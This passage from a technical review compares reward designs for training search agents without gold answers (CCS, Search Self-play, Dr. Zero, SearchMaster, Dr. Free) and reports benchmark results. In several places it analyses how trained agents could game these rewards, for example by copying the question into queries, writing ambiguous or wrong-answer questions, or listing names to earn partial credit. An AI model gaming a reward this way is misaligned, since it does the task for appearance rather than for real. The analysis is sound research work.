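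The objective also has no term for the answer. An agent that copied the question word for word into the search box would achieve the full 3 bits even if the search engine returned nothing useful. An and colleagues call this problem information leakage. Because copying maximizes the unrestricted objective, the method depends on restricting what the reconstructor can see.

### How much the masking matters

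An and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with four versions of the reconstructor's input and measured average accuracy on the seven question-answering benchmarks.

| What the reconstructor reads | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Queries, search results and final answer | 0.561 |
| Queries and search results | 0.545 |
| Search results only | 0.584 |
| Masked queries and search results | 0.606 |

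Removing only the final answer lowered the average by 1.6 points and improved none of the seven benchmarks. An and colleagues conclude that both the final answer and the raw queries provide shortcuts, but they did not test masked queries with the final answer left in, so the table does not show that the answer is harmful once the queries are masked. The raw queries already exposed the question, so deleting the answer may only have removed the reconstructor's one indication of whether the agent had reached a conclusion.

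Masking the queries had a much clearer effect, raising the average by 6.1 points over raw queries. Scores rose on every benchmark, by 2.8 to 4.1 points on the three general ones and 3.8 to 12.0 points on the four multi-hop ones. Leakage probably hurts training by making rollouts hard to tell apart. If all five rollouts contain a query that repeats the question, all five reconstructions are nearly perfect, and GRPO magnifies the small differences that remain.

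The case for showing the masked queries at all is weaker. Adding them to the search results raised the score by 2.2 points, but more than half of that gain came from Bamboogle, where the difference was 11 of 125 questions. On 2WikiMultihopQA, search results alone did better (0.588 against 0.567). An and colleagues' explanation is still reasonable. A passage about Chicago contains many facts, and "What is the population of [LOC]?" indicates which one the agent was searching for.

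Masking can also leave most of a question intact. In one of the paper's examples, the agent used the whole question, "Which pianist born in 1954 composed Wenji?", as its query, and the reconstructor lacked only the word "Wenji". The search had returned a page about Liu Wenjin, a composer born in 1937, which could not supply the missing name, so the trajectory got a low reward. A question such as "Why does bread go stale faster in the fridge?" contains no names, so an agent could copy it in full and masking would hide nothing. Masking also leaves quantities visible, such as "population of approximately 225,000" in another example.

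This could matter most in the specialised fields that gold-free training is intended for. The reconstructor's instructions list tags for people, organisations, places and miscellaneous names, and a general-purpose name recogniser may not mark a drug, a gene or a legal doctrine. Reinforcement learning could also teach the agent to describe things instead of naming them, for example by searching for "the tallest building in Dubai".

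The hidden signals in CycleGAN are a less direct worry here. Both of its networks changed during training, and Chu and colleagues observed that the one that took maps as input became increasingly sensitive to the faint signal. Gemini, the reconstructor, is fixed and cannot learn a private code this way, so the agent can only use hints that Gemini can already interpret. The agent also doesn't write the search results, whereas a translation model writes all the text its round trip depends on.

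### Whether a recovered question means a good search

CCS is based on the hypothesis that the question can be recovered from a good search. Using recoverability as a reward requires the converse, that a search is good if the question can be recovered from it, which can be false.

#### Searches that never find the answer

Suppose the agent makes all three queries in the Burj Khalifa example, but the last result describes Chicago without giving its population. The queries and the earlier results are enough to recover the question, although the agent has not found the answer.

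An and colleagues address this in the reconstructor's instructions, under the principle "No Evidence, No Question". The reconstructor must output "N/A" if the search results cannot fill the tags, contradict or fail to support the rest of a query, or lack the facts the queries were meant to find. It must also do this if the trajectory fits several questions equally well. A reconstructor that follows these rules would output "N/A" for the search without a population figure. The reward formula has no separate case for "N/A", so the reward would be the similarity between the question and the text "N/A", which should be low.

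This closes the gap, but it makes the reconstructor partly a judge of whether the evidence is sufficient. In this example, the reconstructor could recover the question without Chicago's population, but it withholds the question because it is instructed to check for that fact. It can therefore make the same mistakes as a judge model, such as accepting a passage about Chicago's metropolitan area as evidence about the city.

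It is unclear how much of the benefit comes from cycle consistency and how much from having Gemini check the evidence, because the experiments include no version that omits the "N/A" rules and none that rewards the agent simply for avoiding an "N/A". The Constitutional Judge, which scored 0.580 with the same model, is an imperfect comparison because it applied different criteria and also read the final answer.

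A simpler baseline is also missing. The reconstructor has to find the masked names in the search results, so a program that checks whether the names in the question appear there might provide much of the same signal. A translation study suggests this baseline is worth testing. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) used back-translation to flag errors in English translations of Pali, the language of early Buddhist scripture. When reviewers could check 20% of 3,000 translations, back-translation caught 67.1% of the major errors, while a simpler score, based on how unusual the source text was and how far a translation differed from other translations of it, caught 71.0%.

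#### Search results that give the question away

The search results can leak the question as well. Few Wikipedia passages contain questions like those in the benchmarks, but the open web has quiz sites, forums and copies of published datasets. An agent trained on the open web could learn to write queries that bring up pages repeating the question, whether or not they answer it. The "N/A" rules should catch pages without an answer if Gemini applies them strictly. Masking names in the results would be a poor remedy because the reconstructor needs those names to fill the tags in the queries.

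A strong reconstructor can also fill gaps from memory. *INVAR-Agri* notes the same problem in translation, where a good backward system can recover the original meaning from a wrong translation. An and colleagues tell Gemini to use only facts that appear in the search results but do not report how often it complies.

#### The final answer

The reward does not depend on the agent's final answer. In one example from the paper, the agent was asked whether the scientist George Adomian or Edward Keonjian lived longer, and its trajectory earned a high reward. The agent had found that Keonjian lived from 1909 to 1999 and Adomian from 1922 to 1996. It would have earned the same reward if it had wrongly answered "Adomian".

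The answer shares the trajectory's advantage, so training makes a wrong answer after a good search more likely, just as it would a right one. CCS relies on the model already being able to read an answer from good evidence. This assumption is reasonable when the answer is a name or date in a passage, but riskier when the agent has to calculate something or choose between conflicting sources.

Earlier methods reconstructed the question from the answer instead. *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) proposed a set of measures for evaluating RAG systems without reference answers. One of them, answer relevance, has a language model write several questions that the answer could be answering, then computes their cosine similarity to the original question (*REANIMATOR*, 2025). This shows whether an answer is on topic but not whether it is true, since "The population of Chicago is 9 million" is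 as easy to match to its question as the correct figure. *Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain* (2024) compared such measures with expert assessments in telecommunications and judged answer relevance to be unreliable, partly because it uses cosine similarity.

*CCQA* (2025) uses reconstruction to choose an answer after training. If a small language model's solutions to a problem produce no clear majority, the method generates a question from each solution and picks the solution whose question is most similar to the original. CCS makes nearly the same comparison, but reconstructs the question from the search without the answer.

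In their work on grounding across sources, Zhao and colleagues instead froze the search results and rewarded only the written answer. The two rewards could complement each other, with reconstruction used to train the search and a grounding check used to train the answer.

#### False pages and prior knowledge

CCS cannot detect a false source. If a page wrongly gives Kentwood as Britney Spears's birthplace, the question about the singer behind "Curious" is just as easy to reconstruct as it is from a page that correctly gives McComb, so both searches would get about the same reward. A majority vote could do worse by penalising the correct search.

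Some good searches would score badly. If the question asks for the population of the birthplace of the Burj Khalifa's designer, an agent that already knows the designer is Adrian Smith could start by searching for his birthplace. It would reach the right answer with two queries, but the reconstructor would probably ask for the population of Adrian Smith's birthplace, without mentioning the tower. The reward therefore favours agents that look up every fact in the chain, even those they already know. This makes answers easier to check, but it adds unnecessary searches when the model's own knowledge is reliable.

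Extra checking can also lower the reward, because the instructions require the reconstructed question to account for every query. In the perfume example, the agent's third search, for the location of McComb, could lead the reconstructor to add a request that the user never made.

### What it costs to run

An and colleagues trained each agent for 300 steps on 32 H100 GPUs, with five rollouts per question and a batch size of 512. One run needs 768,000 reconstructions if the batch size counts questions, or 153,600 if it counts rollouts. Each reconstruction can involve a lot of text, because the agent can search up to three times before it answers and each search can return up to 8,192 tokens.

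An and colleagues list the extra model as a practical limitation but say it uses little compute compared with the rest of the training. A judge model is also called once per rollout, so CCS should take about as much compute as training with a judge of the same size.

All the published CCS agents used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the reconstructor. An and colleagues did not test a smaller model, which an organisation could run itself. A weak reconstructor might fail to recover questions from good searches or ignore the "N/A" rules, and either failure would make the reward less accurate.

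### Related work since April 2026

By early December 2026, no other group appeared to have published a replication, critique or direct successor of CCS, so the evidence for it, including average scores close to Search-R1's, comes from a single paper.

*Recon* (2026) uses a similar reward for a different task, training a model to explain why a user took a particular action. Another model receives the context and the explanation and predicts the action, and the reward measures how closely the prediction matches the user's actual action. Leakage is a problem here too, because an explanation that states the action makes the prediction trivial. *Recon* relies on instructing the model not to reveal the action. This is weaker protection than deleting or masking text, since reinforcement learning can reward the model for getting around the instruction.

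*R-C2* (2026) applies cycle-consistent reinforcement learning to reasoning that combines text and images. *WorldCycle* (2026) applies it to models that generate video in response to a user's movements, which should show the same view again when the user returns to the starting point. On combinations of movements, accuracy rose from 0.136 to 0.553, 11% higher than with a rival method, WorldCompass. The reward in *WorldCycle* directly measures something users want, whereas recovering the question is only indirect evidence that a search agent has succeeded.

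Another way to train search agents without gold answers is to start from an answer and build a question around it, as ZEST-SEARCH does in *Heterogeneous Co-Evolution Learning for Tool-Efficient Search Agents with Zero Labels* (2026). Software can then check the agent's final answer directly.

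## Agents that write their own questions with known answers

Writing a question for a known answer is easier than answering an unfamiliar question. Someone who has read that Britney Spears launched the perfume "Curious" and was born in McComb can ask where the singer behind "Curious" was born and already know the answer. Several research groups have language models do this at scale. One model, the proposer, starts from a fact or a document and writes a question with a known answer. Another, the solver, searches for the answer, and an ordinary answer check, such as exact match, determines its reward. The answer is synthetic rather than gold because no person annotated the pair.

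This check depends on the quality of the question-answer pair. The synthetic answer may be wrong, or the question may have several right answers or need no real search. Methods of this kind differ mainly in how they handle these faults.

### Search Self-play

In Search Self-play, which Lu and colleagues published in October 2025, a single language model both writes and answers the questions, with different instructions for each role.

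1. The software draws a batch of answers, such as "Castle Drogo", from a fixed list.
2. For each answer, the proposer searches for connected facts and writes a question that leads to it.
3. Simple rules discard questions that are very short, that contain the answer, or that the proposer wrote without searching.
4. A model tries to answer each remaining question without searching, using only the documents the proposer found and four unrelated ones. If it fails, the software discards the question.
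5. The solver makes five attempts at each surviving question, this time with the search engine and without the proposer's documents.
6. GRPO updates the model on the solver's attempts. REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that needs only one rollout per prompt, updates it on the proposer's.

For a question whose answer was Castle Drogo, the proposer found that the castle's architect, Edwin Lutyens, had also created a garden at Hestercombe House with Gertrude Jekyll. It then asked which 20th-century castle in Devon was designed by the architect who created that garden with Jekyll. The solver needed two searches, one to identify the architect and one to find the castle.

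The proposer's reward is the share of the solver's attempts that fail, so the proposer gets 0.6 if two of five succeed. This makes the proposer write harder questions as the solver improves. But the proposer could earn the full reward with a question whose stated answer is wrong, which the document check in step 4 is meant to prevent.

Lu and colleagues tested the check by removing it and by varying the number of unrelated documents. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average accuracy in percent, as graded by a judge model.

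| Training | NQ, TriviaQA and PopQA | Four multi-hop benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 36.5 |
| Self-play without the check | 49.5 | 36.7 |
| Check with no unrelated documents | 58.5 | 38.2 |
| Check with one | 58.5 | 36.9 |
| Check with four | 60.0 | 41.6 |
| Check with seven | 57.8 | 35.9 |

Self-play barely improved on the untrained model without the check. Adding the check produced large gains on the simpler benchmarks, regardless of the number of unrelated documents. The multi-hop results are less convincing, since only the version with four unrelated documents did notably well and the version with seven scored slightly below the untrained model.

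The unrelated documents are meant to catch questions that have a clear answer only within the pages the proposer retrieved. For example, a proposer that has retrieved five biographies could ask "Who is the earliest-born individual?", which is easy to answer from those five pages but impossible to answer from all of Wikipedia. Adding an unrelated biography can expose the problem. Other ambiguous questions still get through. For the answer "Otis Williams", the proposer once wrote only "Temptations singer". The group has had many singers, but the question passed because the retrieved documents were mostly about Williams. A solver that does its own search may well name a different singer, and the more often it does, the higher the proposer's reward.

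Training both the proposer and the solver worked better than training either alone. Average accuracy over the seven benchmarks was 41.5% with no training, 41.7% when only the proposer trained, 44.2% when only the solver trained, and 49.5% when both did. When only the solver trained, its reward soon reached about 0.9 because the questions had become too easy for it.

The proposer's training is also easily disrupted. In the main setup, an invalid question gets a reward of zero. When Lu and colleagues instead deducted 0.1, the proposer's output became more random and the share of valid questions fell towards zero. The software kept filling the batches with old questions. The solver overfitted to these, so its reward kept rising and gave no sign of the problem.

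### Dr. Zero

Search Self-play needs a list of answers, and Lu and colleagues took 50,000 from public training sets, including those of NQ and HotpotQA. *Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues, January 2026, revised July 2026) does not need a list, because its proposer writes the answers as well as the questions. The proposer receives a Wikipedia passage and a number of hops, picks something mentioned in the passage, and searches for a chain of facts that starts there. The starting point counts as the first hop, so a three-hop question should take two searches to write. The proposer and solver are separate copies of the same base model and train in alternating turns of 50 steps.

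If k of the solver's n attempts match the synthetic answer, the proposer's reward is

r = (n − k)/(n − 1) if 0 < k < n, and 0 otherwise,

plus up to 0.5 for correct formatting. With five attempts, the two methods reward the proposer as follows, leaving out the formatting bonus.

| Attempts that match | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search Self-play | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
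| Dr. Zero | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The important change is in the first column. If no attempt matches the synthetic answer, the question may be very hard or that answer may be wrong. Either way, the solver learns nothing from the question because all five rewards are equal.

Ambiguous questions can still score well under this rule. If a question has five equally good answers, so that each attempt has a 20% chance of matching the one the proposer chose, the average reward is 0.59. A clear question that the solver gets right 60% of the time earns only 0.49.

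Yue and colleagues also tried a reward that peaks when about half the attempts succeed, which would favour the clear question. After one round of training, a 3-billion-parameter solver averaged 0.295 exact match with that reward and 0.304 with the standard one. The whole difference comes from Bamboogle, where the solver trained with the standard reward answered nine more questions correctly. On the other six benchmarks together, the alternative reward was marginally ahead.

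#### Grouping questions by hops

Rewarding a proposer takes a lot of compute because the solver must attempt each question several times. Ordinary GRPO would also need several questions from the same passage to compare their rewards. Four questions with four attempts each take 4 + 16 = 20 rollouts per passage. Yue and colleagues have the proposer write one question per passage and the solver attempt it five times, which takes 1 + 5 = 6 rollouts. They keep GRPO's advantage formula but compare each question's reward with those of all questions in the batch that have the same number of hops.

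The method is called hop-grouped relative policy optimization (HRPO). Grouping questions by hop count matters because one-hop questions are usually easier and so earn lower rewards. With a single average for the whole batch, a good one-hop question could look worse than a mediocre four-hop one. By default, 40% of the questions have one hop, 30% two, 20% three and 10% four, so a batch of 256 has about 102 one-hop questions and 26 four-hop ones.

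HRPO cut each round of proposer training from 10.6 hours to 4.2 on eight H100 processors. The solver's average score was 0.326 with HRPO and 0.320 with ordinary GRPO, but GRPO scored higher on three of the four multi-hop benchmarks.

#### Comparison with other data-free methods

Yue and colleagues compared Dr. Zero with SQLM and R-Zero, two earlier methods in which a model writes its own problems. They had to add search to both. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the average exact match over the seven benchmarks was 0.233 for SQLM, 0.256 for R-Zero and 0.326 for Dr. Zero. R-Zero nearly matched Dr. Zero on NQ (0.389 against 0.397) but scored far lower on 2WikiMultihopQA (0.128 against 0.291).

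One reason may be that the earlier methods rarely produce multi-hop questions. In a sample of 500 questions from each, a language model classified 93.4% of SQLM's and 95.6% of R-Zero's as single-hop. Yue and colleagues did not report the same test for Dr. Zero. They noted that its schedule calls for two or more hops in 60% of the questions, but the proposer may not have produced them.

The gains also levelled off quickly. The 3-billion-parameter solver scored 0.304 after the first round, then 0.319 and 0.326. The 7-billion-parameter solver rose from 0.366 to 0.372, then fell to 0.360.

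### Wrong answers that survive the filters

Yue and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards "reduce, but do not eliminate," wrong and ambiguous answers, and two of their examples illustrate this. In one, the proposer asks which formula determines whether a spot weld will fail "based on the carbon equivalent" and answers "The carbon equivalent formula". In another, it asks which Melbourne footballer besides Steven Febey played in both the 1988 and 2000 Australian Football League grand finals, and answers Robert Harvey, who spent his whole career at a rival club, St Kilda. The proposer had come up with his name from memory, then searched for it and treated the results as confirmation.

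A wrong synthetic answer does harm when the solver sometimes makes the same mistake as the proposer. For example, if the solver finds the same misleading page in some of its attempts, training rewards the attempts that relied on it. If the solver never gives the wrong answer, all its attempts earn zero and the question does no direct harm. Dr. Zero's reward favours questions on which some attempts match the synthetic answer and others do not, which includes the harmful ones.

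The document check in Search Self-play has the same weakness, since it tests whether the proposer's documents support the answer, and those documents may be wrong. As with majority votes, scattered errors may largely cancel out across a batch, but errors the proposer makes consistently would not.

### Paths from a knowledge graph

Many of the proposer's questions are invalid early in training. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents*, reran Search Self-play and found that only 8.3% of its early questions passed the document check. Lu and colleagues had observed the pass rate rise from near zero to about 50% over a full run. Wu and colleagues blame the fact that the proposer starts with only an answer. In one of the original paper's examples, the proposer was given only the name "George Smith", found a politician,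 a historian and an artist, and had to choose one to build a question around.

They therefore give the proposer a path through Wikidata, a collaborative database that stores facts as links between entities. Before training, a language model builds each path one link at a time, choosing links that form a natural chain. In the paper's example, the path runs from Einstein to ETH Zurich, Zurich, Switzerland and finally Bern, the answer. The proposer also sees some side branches, which it can use to make the question harder. With these paths, more of its questions passed the check early in training.

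The same path supplies a reward for partial progress. Its intermediate entities serve as waypoints, and a solver that gets the answer wrong still earns something for mentioning them in its reasoning. The reward for attempt i is

Rᵢ = 1 if the answer is correct, and 0.3 × gᵢ/g_max otherwise,

where gᵢ is the share of waypoints that the attempt mentions and g_max is the highest share among the attempts at that question. An attempt in the wrong format gets no partial credit. Correct answers always earn 1, whatever route the solver took.

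Suppose all five attempts at the Bern question fail, and they mention three, two, one, zero and zero of the four waypoints. With an ordinary answer check, all five rewards would be zero and there would be no update. With partial credit, the rewards are 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +1.54, +0.69, −0.17, −1.03 and −1.03. The factor of 0.3 was presumably meant to keep partial credit small, but it has no effect here because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The attempt that mentions three waypoints gets a large positive advantage, which also makes its wrong answer more likely.

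Waypoints are also only a rough sign of progress. The software checks for the exact name in the model's reasoning, so an agent could earn credit by listing plausible names. The correlation between waypoint coverage and correctness started near or below zero and rose to 0.16.

The combined method outperformed Search Self-play on average in all nine settings that Wu and colleagues tested. For Qwen2.5-7B-Base, average accuracy was 49.4% compared with 44.9%, and most of the difference came from multi-hop questions (41.5% compared with 34.2%). Part of this gap may reflect a weak rerun of Search Self-play, which gained 23.2 points over the untrained model in the rerun but 26.4 in the original paper. The combined method gained 27.7 points.

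In an ablation on Qwen3-8B, partial credit seems to have helped more than better questions did. The average score was 54.9% for Search Self-play, 55.2% with only the paths added, and 56.1% with both the paths and partial credit.

Search Self-play takes its answers from the training sets of NQ and HotpotQA, so some of its success might come from people having already chosen what is worth asking about. In a control experiment, Wu and colleagues replaced those answers with the end points of their Wikidata paths and changed nothing else. Average accuracy fell by 0.8 points for one model and 0.7 for another, so the dataset answers seem to matter little. Search Self-play still gets outside help from a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which runs the document check.

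### SearchMaster: rewarding search depth

A valid question can still be poor training material for a search agent. In *SearchMaster* (August 2026), Tan, Cao and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B write 10,000 questions with an ordinary self-play prompt, then had a judge model, GLM-5, sort them. Only 24.2% were multi-hop questions, meaning they required combining several documents. Another 47.1% involved several entities but could be answered with a single lookup, and the remaining 28.7% either gave the answer away or lacked support in the documents.

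Tan and colleagues first changed the proposer's task. The proposer must now build an explicit chain of evidence across documents before writing a question that requires the whole chain. A frozen copy of the original model rejects questions with unsupported answers and those it can answer from memory. The new prompt raised the share of true multi-hop questions to 45.6% with the untrained model and to 78.6% after training. The share of invalid questions fell to 15.8% before training and 6.4% after.

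The second change concerns difficulty. Dr. Zero measures it by how often the solver succeeds, but a solver can fail at a simple lookup and succeed at a long search. SearchMaster counts the distinct queries in each successful attempt and takes the lowest count, h_min. If some but not all of the eight attempts succeed, the proposer's reward is

r = 0.2 + 0.8 × min(h_min/10, 1).

For example, if four attempts succeed after 3, 6, 9 and 12 queries, h_min is 3 and the reward is 0.44. The shortest attempt shows that three queries are enough to answer the question. If the shortest had taken nine queries, the reward would have been 0.92.

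With a reward based on the success rate, h_min rose at first and then settled at 2 to 3 as the solver improved. With the depth reward, it stayed between 8 and 10. h_min depends on the solver's behavior as well as the question, because unnecessary searches also raise it.

The third change penalizes agents for opening documents too often relative to searching. SearchMaster's agents can open whole documents as well as search, and during training they opened more and more of them per search. In attempts late in training with at least twice as many openings as searches, 56.3% of the excess openings were of documents the agent had already seen. The penalty now starts above 1.5 openings per search and reaches its maximum of 0.5 at 2.5 openings per search. For instance, an agent with 20 openings and 10 searches loses 0.25 from its reward. It could avoid the penalty by opening documents less often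 or by searching more.

Tan and colleagues trained two models on questions developed from just 1,280 starting documents. They tested the models on six benchmarks of hard questions that require long searches, and GPT-5 graded the answers. The table shows percent accuracy before and after training.

| Benchmark | 9B before | 9B after | 27B before | 27B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 30.12 | 60.24 | 54.46 | 72.29 |
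| BrowseComp | 20.93 | 28.75 | 26.46 | 41.94 |
| GAIA | 50.49 | 57.28 | 58.25 | 75.73 |
| SEAL-0 | 26.13 | 35.14 | 30.63 | 38.34 |
| WebWalkerQA | 41.47 | 59.71 | 63.68 | 66.91 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 60.00 | 68.00 | 74.00 | 80.00 |
| Average | 38.19 | 51.52 | 51.25 | 62.54 |

The largest gains were on BrowseComp-Plus, the benchmark most like the training environment. Both use a fixed document collection, though not the same one, and the tests used the same embedding model for retrieval as training did. The other five benchmarks use the live web, which the agents had never searched in training. On these, both models gained an average of about 10 points, which is good evidence that the skill transfers.

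Half of the 9-billion-parameter model's gain on BrowseComp-Plus came from self-play without the three changes. Self-play with the same filters but a success-rate reward raised its score from 30.1% to 45.2%. Adding the evidence chains and the depth reward raised it to 57.7%, and adding the penalty for excess openings raised it to 60.2%.

### Dr. Free: dropping difficulty from the reward

*Dr. Free* (Qian, Liang and colleagues, September 2026) supplies a check that was missing for Dr. Zero, on whether the proposer searches when it writes multi-hop questions. It reproduced the method with two models and examined 33,923 questions from each. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the proposer wrote all but one of the 20,201 supposedly multi-hop questions without searching, and 96.4% of the answers were already in the starting passage. With Qwen3-4B, it skipped the search for 84.7% of such questions, and 83.9%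 of the answers were in the passage.

The examples in Yue and colleagues' paper do include searches, so their proposer may have behaved better than the reproductions. But Dr. Zero's difficulty reward doesn't discourage the shortcut, because a question about an obscure detail of one passage can be as hard for the solver as a real multi-hop question. If the label shows only how many hops the prompt requested, HRPO's groups are also much less meaningful.

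Dr. Free gives the proposer a ready-made chain of one to three links from Wikidata, with a Wikipedia passage for each entity. It then rewards questions that need all the passages. A frozen model, called the anchor, measures how probable the answer A is, given the question q and some context c:

ℓ(A | q, c) = the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.

For a multi-hop question, the software computes this once with all the passages and again with each of several shortcuts: no passage, the starting passage alone, the results of a single search with the question itself, and each passage of the chain alone. The gain is the difference between the full evidence and the best shortcut:

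g = ℓ(A | q, all passages) − max over shortcuts of ℓ(A | q, shortcut).

Suppose the answer's tokens have an average log-probability of −0.5 with all the passages and −2.5 with the best shortcut. The gain is 2, so the full evidence makes each token about 7.4 times as probable on average. The reward for a positive gain g is 3·tanh(g/3), which levels off at 3, so this question would receive 1.75. If the starting passage alone gave −0.4, the gain would be −0.1 and the question would receive no reward. Only correctly formatted questions whose answer appears in a suitable passage can receive this reward.

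Computing the reward takes little time because no solver has to attempt the question. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, 50 proposer updates took 0.82 hours instead of 7.88. Solver training took as long as before, but the estimated time for a whole round fell from 22.0 hours to 8.6.

Qian and colleagues then had a judge model check 100 questions from each of three methods for the same shortcuts. The method in the middle row of the table uses Dr. Free's chains with a difficulty reward.

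| Method | Answerable from memory | From the starting passage | From one search | From any one part of the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. Zero | 17% | 81% | 65% | 88% |
| Wikidata chains with difficulty reward | 48% | 20% | 45% | 51% |
| Dr. Free | 5% | 3% | 2% | 5% |

The chains made the starting passage less likely to contain everything needed to answer, but nearly half the resulting questions could be answered from memory. Dr. Free's low rates are partly expected, because its reward penalises these four shortcuts. The rates matter less than whether the solver learned more.

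It did, mostly on multi-hop questions. Qian and colleagues list exact-match scores for four of the methods with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They took the scores for the earlier methods from papers whose test setups differ somewhat. The averages are below.

| Method | Three single-hop benchmarks | Four multi-hop benchmarks | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search Self-play | 0.453 | 0.281 | 0.355 |
| Knowledge-graph paths | 0.443 | 0.295 | 0.358 |
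| Dr. Zero | 0.477 | 0.293 | 0.372 |
| Dr. Free | 0.482 | 0.341 | 0.401 |

An ablation with the 3-billion-parameter model separates the effect of the reward from that of the chains. Dr. Free averaged 0.375. Replacing its new reward with the difficulty reward lowered the average to 0.343, and using both rewards gave 0.340, so adding the difficulty reward didn't help. Keeping the new reward but removing the chains gave 0.335. An untrained proposer that worked from the chains produced the worst solver, which averaged 0.306.

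The new reward can also fail if the anchor is not updated along with the solver. In the standard method, the latest solver becomes the anchor after each round. When Qian and colleagues kept the original model as the anchor for a second round, the solver's training reward was higher than usual, but its score on held-out questions fell from 0.363 to 0.243. They attribute the drop to the proposer, which had learned to write questions that suited the old anchor but were now too easy for the solver. This is the same kind of collapse as with majority votes, although the solver's reward was an ordinary answer check.

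Dr. Free limits ambiguity mainly through its choice of links. It leaves out names that could refer to more than one entity and uses only about 40 types of relation that should lead to a single answer, such as the author of a book. But some of these relations, such as a person's occupation, employer or award, can still have more than one right answer. Adding four-link chains to the mixture lowered the average score from 0.375 to 0.349, possibly because the longer chains produced less reliable questions.

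The answers come from Wikidata, and the reward measures only whether the passages make those answers more probable. This works well for questions about people, places and films, which volunteers have catalogued in detail. To use the method on its own archive, a hospital or law firm would first need a comparable graph of the facts in that archive.

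## Results against agents trained on gold answers

An and colleagues ran the most complete comparison of proxy rewards with gold answers. They trained search agents from three Qwen models on NQ and HotpotQA questions, using either gold answers (Search-R1), self-certainty, the Constitutional Judge or question reconstruction (CCS) for the reward. For majority vote, they trained separately on each test benchmark's questions. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to grade every agent's answers against the gold answers of the seven benchmarks.

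The table shows average accuracy. The untrained agent is Search-o1, which only prompts the model to search. The percentages are the gain recovered relative to Search-R1.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Search-o1) | 0.486 | 0.364 | 0.607 |
| Gold answers (Search-R1) | 0.601 | 0.649 | 0.649 |
| Majority vote (TTRL) | 0.544 (50%) | 0.543 (63%) | 0.583 (−57%) |
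| Self-certainty (RLIF) | 0.526 (35%) | 0.574 (74%) | 0.582 (−60%) |
| Judge | 0.580 (82%) | 0.579 (75%) | 0.624 (40%) |
| Reconstruction (CCS) | 0.606 (104%) | 0.636 (95%) | 0.662 (131%) |

CCS had the highest average of the four proxies with all three models and beat Search-R1 with two of them. Self-certainty and voting, the two rewards based on the model's own answers, did much worse than in mathematics, where both recovered more than half of the gain in the results Wilson and colleagues collected. With the 32-billion-parameter model, both left the agent scoring lower than before training. Self-certainty lowered its score on six of the seven benchmarks and voting on five, even though the voting agents were trained on the test questions.

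Some of these percentages depend as much on the starting point as on the reward. The untrained 4-billion-parameter agent was poor at searching. It averaged 0.364 when it decided how to search, while the same model averaged 0.461 with ordinary RAG, which runs a single search. Measured from the RAG score, the share of the gain recovered with this model falls to 44% for voting, 60% for self-certainty, 63% for the judge and 93% for CCS. With the 32-billion-parameter model, gold answers added only 4.2 points, so each point of accuracy changes the share recovered by 24 percentage points.

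Search-R1 is the only demanding gold-supervised baseline in this comparison, so any claim that a proxy matches supervised training has to be based on the comparison with Search-R1. An and colleagues also tested supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to write the gold answer directly. It averaged 0.295, 0.247 and 0.354 with the three models, far below the untrained search agents.

### Multi-hop questions separate the rewards

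Most of the rewards worked well on the three single-hop benchmarks. With the 7-billion-parameter model, for instance, the judge-trained agent averaged 0.734 and Search-R1 averaged 0.731. The differences are much larger on the four multi-hop benchmarks, whose averages are below.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Search-o1) | 0.425 | 0.321 | 0.510 |
| Gold answers (Search-R1) | 0.504 | 0.548 | 0.601 |
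| Majority vote (TTRL) | 0.417 | 0.382 | 0.489 |
| Self-certainty (RLIF) | 0.395 | 0.455 | 0.467 |
| Judge | 0.465 | 0.444 | 0.609 |
| Reconstruction (CCS) | 0.503 | 0.531 | 0.595 |

Voting and self-certainty made two of the three models worse at multi-hop questions. Both rewards depend only on the final answer, since An and colleagues computed self-certainty over the final response alone. An agent that stops after one search can still give the same answer every time with high certainty, so either reward does little to encourage a search for the second fact the question requires. This explanation is plausible, but the scores alone cannot confirm it.

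The judge recovered 50% and 54% of the multi-hop gain with the two smaller models and slightly outscored Search-R1 with the largest. CCS recovered 99%, 93% and 93%. These percentages vary less across models than CCS's overall percentages and are, if anything, better evidence that reconstruction teaches an agent to search. Search-R1 still scored slightly higher than CCS on multi-hop questions with all three models, which the overall averages don't show.

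### How firm the ranking is

The next table shows how far CCS was ahead of Search-R1 on each benchmark, in percentage points. Negative numbers mean that Search-R1 was ahead.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | +1.9 | −1.6 | +5.2 |
| TriviaQA | +0.8 | −1.9 | +1.6 |
| PopQA | +1.2 | +1.2 | +4.6 |
| HotpotQA | +1.1 | −1.3 | +1.8 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | −5.0 | −6.2 | −1.8 |
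| MuSiQue | −0.5 | −1.5 | +0.6 |
| Bamboogle | +4.0 | +2.4 | −3.0 |
| Average of all seven | +0.5 | −1.3 | +1.3 |
| Average without Bamboogle | −0.1 | −1.9 | +2.0 |

With the 7-billion-parameter model, CCS's lead over Search-R1 came from Bamboogle, where it was ahead by 4.0 points, or five of 125 questions. On the other six benchmarks together, Search-R1 was ahead by 0.1 points.

Bamboogle has the same weight in the average as PopQA, which has more than 14,000 test questions. For an agent that answers about 60% of Bamboogle questions correctly, the standard error of the score (the typical error due to the choice of questions) is 4.4 points. This adds 0.6 points of uncertainty to the seven-benchmark average, more than the difference between the two agents. If all seven test sets are complete, the standard error of the average is about 0.7 points, and Bamboogle accounts for 90% of its variance.

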